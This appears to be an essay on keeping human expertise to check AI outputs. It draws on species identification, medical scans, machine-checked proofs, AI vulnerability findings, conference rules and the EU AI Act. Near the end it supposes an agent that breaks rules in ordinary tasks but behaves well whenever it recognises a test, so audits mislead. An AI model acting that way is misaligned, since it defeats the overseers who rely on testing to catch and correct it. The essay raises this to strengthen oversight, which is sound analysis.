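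Several organisations want to record more expertise than identification keys do. A contributor to Taxonomy Australia suggested a guide to the evidence that specialists in each group normally require before describing a species, partly to preserve what senior taxonomists know. iNaturalist's December 2025 demonstration is about "scaling" identification expertise so that a few people's knowledge can help with far more observations. TETTRIs built an online marketplace where users can find specialists and their services. It helps users find a second opinion, but it records who has the knowledge, not the knowledge itself, so an entry loses its value when that person retires.

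Calbet explains that written records are incomplete because some skill is tacit, meaning people can use it without being able to explain it fully. An experienced plankton biologist may see that a culture is stressed or a preparation is behaving abnormally, but this rarely appears in the methods section of a paper. People pass on such knowledge by working together. Calbet thinks it disappears when universities cut laboratory time, shorten field placements and treat the study of organisms as an introductory subject, and argues that graduate programmes should instead require taxonomy and fieldwork.

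The most important tacit skill for someone who checks a classifier may be knowing when to doubt an answer. A guide can list the differences between two species, but it is less likely to explain why a specialist asked for the specimen after seeing an ordinary photograph.

Recordings could capture some of this if specialists worked through difficult specimens aloud, including the names they considered and rejected. A museum could keep each recording with its specimen, so that anyone using it later can examine the same features. To test the recordings, the museum could teach one group of beginners with a key, a second with the key and recordings, and a third with the key and a specialist in the room. If the third group caught many more of a classifier's errors than the second, the recordings would be missing something important.

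### Keeping some identification manual

A programme can keep its experts in practice by having them do some of the routine identification themselves, even where the classifier is good enough to do it.

The laboratory with 20,000 specimens could set aside 1,000 (5%) at random each year. A trainee and a specialist would each identify all 1,000 without seeing the classifier's answers or each other's. They would then discuss their disagreements, so that the trainee gets the correction that trainees lost when identification was automated.

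| Work | Specimens | Speed per hour | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: specialist names everything | 20,000 | 40 | 500 |
| After: specialist names what the classifier leaves | 4,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Random sample, specialist | 1,000 | 40 | 25 |
| Random sample, trainee | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |

The manual sample raises the total after automation from 200 hours to 275, not counting the discussions, so the laboratory saves 45% of its original hours instead of 60%. In return, the specialist gets practice and the laboratory gets an audit of the classifier. If the classifier is about 95% accurate and the specialist's identifications are reliable, 1,000 specimens are enough to estimate the classifier's accuracy to within 1.4 percentage points.

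About 800 of the 1,000 would belong to common species. These suit the trainee, but the specialist also needs harder material, which could come from old museum specimens with their labels covered. The 5% share of manual work is only a starting point, since the right amount will depend on the group. If yearly test scores fall, the laboratory should increase the share.

It would be safer to list the identification that trainees and experts do by hand in the budget as training and auditing, with its own hours. If it is counted as routine identification, managers may be tempted to cut it because a machine could do it faster.

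### How many recruits a group needs

Practice keeps current experts accurate, but they still retire. If numbers are steady, the number of experts in post depends on how many start each year and how long they stay:

experts in post = recruits per year × years of service

Suppose a programme wants four independent checkers for one group of organisms. Three is the smallest number whose error rates it can estimate from their answers alone, and a fourth allows for illness or a vacancy. If each serves for 25 years:

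recruits per year = 4 / 25 = 0.16, or one about every six years

A museum needs so few recruits that hiring them is easy to neglect. It could recruit nobody for ten years and still seem well staffed, until two people retired in quick succession. Hiring also needs to be spread out over time, since four people who start together at the same age will probably leave together.

Some trainees won't end up in the job. If training takes ten years, and the shares from the two PEET surveys are used as examples, the programme would need:

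| Share of trainees who take up a post | One new trainee every | Trainees at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.3 years | 1.6 |
| 79% | 4.9 years | 2.0 |
| 53% | 3.3 years | 3.0 |

If most of the loss comes from a lack of jobs, promising good trainees a job would help more than training twice as many people.

A successor's training must begin well before the specialist retires. Training takes ten years and is followed by two years of working side by side, so the successor to a specialist who will retire at 65 should start when the specialist is 53. A museum that waits until the specialist leaves will have three checkers for the next ten years and will have lost the person best able to teach the newcomer.

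The same formula can estimate how many experts a national scheme could sustain. Sweden's Initiative started 17 doctoral students in ten years, or 1.7 a year. If all of them finished and served for 25 years, the scheme would maintain about 43 experts, enough for ten groups with four checkers each. If only 53% did so, it would maintain about 23, enough for five groups. The scheme's postdoctoral researchers would add to these totals, but some of them had been doctoral students in it.

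Training and practice do not help if an employer abolishes the posts. CAB International, an agricultural and environmental organisation, employed 34 taxonomists in 1992, eight in 2002 and four in 2008, and expected to have none by 2011, according to the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Science and Technology Fifth Report*. If CAB International had stopped hiring in 1992 and those 34 had retired at an even rate over 25 years, about 20 would have remained in 2002 and 12 in 2008. The actual fall was much faster, so a few more graduates each year would not have prevented it.

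Neighbouring countries can share experts. Sweden and Norway have many species in common, and their initiatives coordinate research and let specialists work on both sides of the border. Two checkers in each country could serve both, provided someone tracks when all four will retire. Sharing is harder for New Zealand, where about 70% of the insects and other arthropods have not been described and most native species live nowhere else. According to the University of Auckland article, the country can't bring in foreign experts and expect them to start work immediately.

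## What carries over to checking AI outputs in other fields

Only some lessons from species identification apply to other fields. New Zealand can't easily import specialists on insects that live nowhere else, but a hospital can recruit a radiologist from abroad, and a mathematician in any country can check a proof. The lessons that do apply come from features that other work may share. Software produces answers faster than people can check them, wrong answers often look just like right ones, and the people who can tell them apart learned to do so largely by doing the work that the software now does.

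Four questions help to show whether another field has the same problems:

1. Is there evidence about the right answer that doesn't come from the machine?
2. Can someone go back to the original material?
3. Do errors show themselves later, even if nobody looks for them?
4. Did the work that people now give to AI train the people who check it?

| Field | Independent evidence | Original material | Errors that show themselves | Trained the checkers? |
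|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species identification | Specimens and DNA, which usually need an expert to interpret | Available if someone kept it | Rarely | Yes |
| Medical scans | Biopsies and later diagnoses | Archived scans | Many missed cancers, after months or years | Yes |
| Formal proofs | A proof checker | The whole proof | Faulty steps at once, a misstated theorem perhaps never | Yes |
| Software flaws | A test that triggers the flaw | The program's code | False reports when someone tests them, missed flaws if somebody else finds them | Yes |

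Automating a task doesn't always create a shortage of people who can check the results. Automatic transcription is unlikely to, because people who check a machine's transcript of a meeting learned the language long before they saw a transcript.

### Medical scans and later diagnoses

A radiologist can reread an archived X-ray without seeing the software's answer. If the patient had a biopsy, the pathologist's examination of the tissue provides evidence independent of both the radiologist and the software. A wildlife photograph can be checked in the same way if it is linked to a preserved specimen, but most are not.

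Judging screening by biopsies alone makes it look better than it is, because doctors mainly take biopsies from patients whose scans looked suspicious. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and biopsies confirm 48 cancers. Over the next two years, eight of the 12 missed cancers cause symptoms or appear on another scan.

| When the hospital counts | Cancers it knows about | Share that screening found |
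|---|---|---|
| After the biopsies | 48 | 100% |
| Two years later | 56 | 86% |
| If it knew about every cancer | 60 | 80% |

An expert who checks only the clips reported as Redwing has a worse version of the same problem, because nobody will find out about the Redwings the classifier missed.

After two years, the hospital may have replaced the software, but it can still test the new version on the old scans because it now knows what happened to the patients. Radiologists can test their own skill on the same scans. They shouldn't know the outcomes, because a faint shadow is much easier to see when you know that a tumour grew there. Trainees can practise on the scans too, and the outcomes give them better answers to learn from than many museum labels do.

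Not all of medicine has such an archive. Unless a hospital keeps the video of a colonoscopy, nobody can check later for growths the doctor missed, so a loss of skill like the one suspected in the Polish study would be hard to trace to particular examinations.

### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, software can replace much of the human checking. With the proof checker Lean, someone writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and a core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel is independent of any AI model that wrote the proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check without having to trust a company's claim about the result.

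On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two formulas for a square grid of numbers. If the first row is a, b and the second is c, d, then:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

In larger grids, both formulas add up one product for every way of choosing one number from each row and column, and they differ only in their plus and minus signs. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant. Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's result implies that for an n × n grid, the number of additions and multiplications needed is at least about:

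exp(k · (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(k · (log n)^(1/3))

Here k is a positive constant. The exponent of n on the right keeps growing as the grid gets larger, so the number of steps eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's formal proof has roughly 73,000 lines. OpenAI's has about 440,000. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a few days earlier came with 17.4 million lines. At ten seconds a line, reading them all would take one person about 24 years of full-time work. Lean checks the steps, so nobody has to read them to know that they are valid.

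But Lean can't check whether the theorem it verified is the one in the paper. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) explains that people still have to compare the two, looking for missing conditions and altered definitions. Suppose the formal definition of a calculation accidentally allowed additions but no multiplications. Such a calculation could never produce the product *ad*, so it would be easy to prove that it can't produce the permanent. Lean would accept the proof, even though it wouldn't prove Valiant's conjecture.

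The person who reads the statement has to know the subject. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. A correct theorem about the permanent has to exclude these systems. Anthropic's paper covers every system of the relevant kind, so it needs a different formula for these. A reader who didn't know this might mistake a necessary condition for an error, or not notice a missing case.

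Judging a statement takes far less time than checking a proof, but people have learned to judge statements partly by trying to prove things themselves. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture, found the paper containing its proof impossible to read without AI help.

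Aaronson reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that within a month Moshkovitz had given two talks on the proof and studied it closely with GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. Specialists can therefore come to understand a machine's proof, and AI can help them. But these specialists had spent much of their careers on the problem or related ones. It's unclear whether students who can get an answer from a model at once will develop the same ability.

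### Software flaws that wait for people

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which its Claude models look for security flaws in important software. Outside security firms try to reproduce many of the findings in open-source programs, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers, the people who look after each program's code. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals, which on 2 November were:

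| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Only 17% of the candidates had gone through outside review, which Anthropic calls "the rate limiting step". Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without this review.

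A week later, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, published a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and that maintainers had received reports of another 4,866. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the figure of 629 is higher because Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whatever its status in the ledger. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in its own project.

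Some of the 4,866 reports have already been checked, but a maintainer who accepts a report still has to write a patch, make sure it doesn't break anything else and release it. Correcting a species name takes seconds once somebody knows the right one, so almost all the work in a backlog of identifications is checking. The ledger's totals don't show how much of the software backlog is checking and how much is repair.

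AI can also help repair software flaws, but that work needs expertise too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models, both since superseded, to patch six serious flaws under various conditions. The models rarely closed every route to an attack while leaving the program's behavior unchanged. Some patches passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause, so a maintainer who relied on the tests alone would have accepted them.

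The evidence on whether a finding is real depends on who judges it. A test that makes the program crash is independent of the model, but someone must still decide whether the crash matters for security. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. At curl, a widely used data-transfer program, maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports, rated six as minor and were still considering nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

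The two results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic prioritises findings that look serious for outside review, and it counts a bug as real even if the maintainer already knew about it or doesn't plan to fix it. Curl is also only one program. Neither result comes from a random sample, so we can't use either to estimate what share of all 37,966 candidates are real. Severity ratings show a similar gap. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of them.

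Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The rise in duplicates from two to 1,670 in two months therefore shows that the models had reported many flaws more than once. Garrity, writing for VulnCheck, took it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports were delayed. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them, which is better evidence that the delays were a problem.

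### A conference that wants authors to understand their papers

The organisers of the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, are worried about poor understanding as well as wrong results. In explaining their rules for 2027, they say AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important problems without understanding those problems or why they matter. Someone who submits such a paper might be unable to answer basic questions about it.

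Each person may now submit at most five papers. All authors must be human, and the papers are public and carry their names. Every paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the main ideas. The STOC instructions allow AI to help with slides and editing, but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. They may also use AI to check papers, as long as they make the judgement themselves.

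STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. The public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers, slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect. The number doubled despite the cap, although it might have risen even more without it. If each video was watched by one committee member, the 99 members would spend about seven hours each.

A video is an imperfect test of understanding because an author could rehearse an explanation that a model wrote, and viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask why a step works. A ten-minute live interview would be harder to prepare for, but arranging 1,665 of them would be a lot of work. The committee calls its rules experiments, and it could learn whether they help by interviewing a random sample of authors and comparing their answers with reviewers' opinions of the videos.

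A species identification programme could sometimes ask checkers which characters separate the species from its closest relatives. A checker who had only agreed with the classifier would find this difficult to answer without asking a chatbot.

### What EU law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

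Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Experts need authority so that they can overrule the system when they spot a mistake.

A stricter rule applies to systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check helps less when the same blurred picture misleads both people.

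These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For AI used as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028 (Loyens & Loeff, *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*). Most species classifiers would fall outside both categories.

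The two articles require competent people but don't oblige employers to train successors, test overseers' accuracy every year or keep some of the work manual. An organisation could comply fully while relying on five excellent overseers who all learned the job before AI and will retire within a few years. The Act also has provisions on AI literacy, but a person can understand how AI works without being able to read an X-ray.

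The law could still help indirectly. Taxonomists trained by the American PEET programme often had no relevant job to go to, and a legal requirement for competent overseers gives employers a reason to create such jobs. But if regulators accept a short course on the software as proof of competence, the requirement will do little to preserve the underlying skill.

### Where the comparison breaks down

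A species classifier only gives an answer, but an AI agent can take a series of actions, such as changing code or sending messages, and some of them may be impossible to undo. Checking a sample of its work afterward could show how often it did harm but couldn't prevent that harm. Some actions therefore need approval before they happen, however good the sampling is.

A classifier also doesn't behave differently when someone is checking it, but a more capable system might. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of ordinary tasks but never in tasks it recognises as tests. An auditor could run 300 tests, find no violations and conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The sampling formula would be correct, but the tests wouldn't represent the agent's ordinary work. Choosing real tasks at random after the agent has finished them avoids part of this problem, because the agent can't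 know which ones the auditor will choose. It might still behave differently if it knew people audited some of its work.

The length of the answer matters too. An expert can usually judge a species name as a whole, whereas a report may contain a hundred separate claims. If each claim has an independent 99% chance of being right, then:

P(no errors in the report) = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

An auditor has to decide whether to count wrong claims or reports with at least one error, and whether a trivial mistake counts as much as a dangerous one. Identifying the claims to check also takes time, especially if the most serious error is an omission.

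The organism in a photograph usually belongs to some species, even if nobody can tell which from the picture. Many questions people ask AI have no single correct answer. Two good editors may disagree about which summary of a meeting is better without either being wrong. Severity ratings for software flaws are somewhere in between, since they depend both on facts about the code and on how people use the program. For this kind of work, the share of answers that match one expert's opinion measures agreement more than accuracy.

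### If AI checks AI

AI may soon do the checking better than people, which is a serious objection to preserving so much human expertise. In mathematics, software already verifies more steps than any person could read. For its 2026 conference, STOC offered authors a tool based on Google's Gemini to look for technical mistakes in their papers before submission. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Software maintainers can now choose to receive reports that no human has reviewed, an option Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

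AI checkers can review every output instead of a sample, and boredom doesn't affect their work. If one can be shown to catch more errors than a specialist, paying the specialist to repeat its work would waste money. Specialists are also inconsistent, as the plankton experts were when they counted the same samples twice.

It is hard to show how many errors an AI checker catches. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 mistakes and an AI checker finds 90% of them, leaving 100. A second checker that also finds 90%, and whose misses are independent of the first's, would leave ten. If both checkers learned from the same labels, the second might find only 40 of the remaining 100, leaving 60. If those labels combine two species of copepod under one name, a hundred checkers trained on them could all agree on the wrong identification.

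If three checkers make independent errors, auditors can estimate each one's error rate from the checkers' answers to yes-or-no questions. But auditors can't assume that three AI models make independent errors, even if the models come from different companies, because the companies may have trained them on much of the same material. To find out, auditors have to compare the models' answers with a standard that doesn't come from similar models.

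How much human expertise this requires depends on the standard used to check the outputs. Lean's kernel takes little compute to run, and separate programs can recheck its work, so mathematicians can give up most step-by-step checking and concentrate on the statement being proved. A biopsy costs more and needs a pathologist. For many insects, the standard is a specimen that only a few people can interpret. DNA sequencing can reduce the need for them, but someone must first have identified the organisms in the reference library.

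The objection is therefore largely right about how much checking is needed. A programme that once needed a specialist to name 100,000 insects might need one only to check a random sample of 456. At 40 an hour, this would take about 11 hours a year. The specialist would need the same skill as before, but that is too little work to support a job, and probably too little to keep someone in practice.
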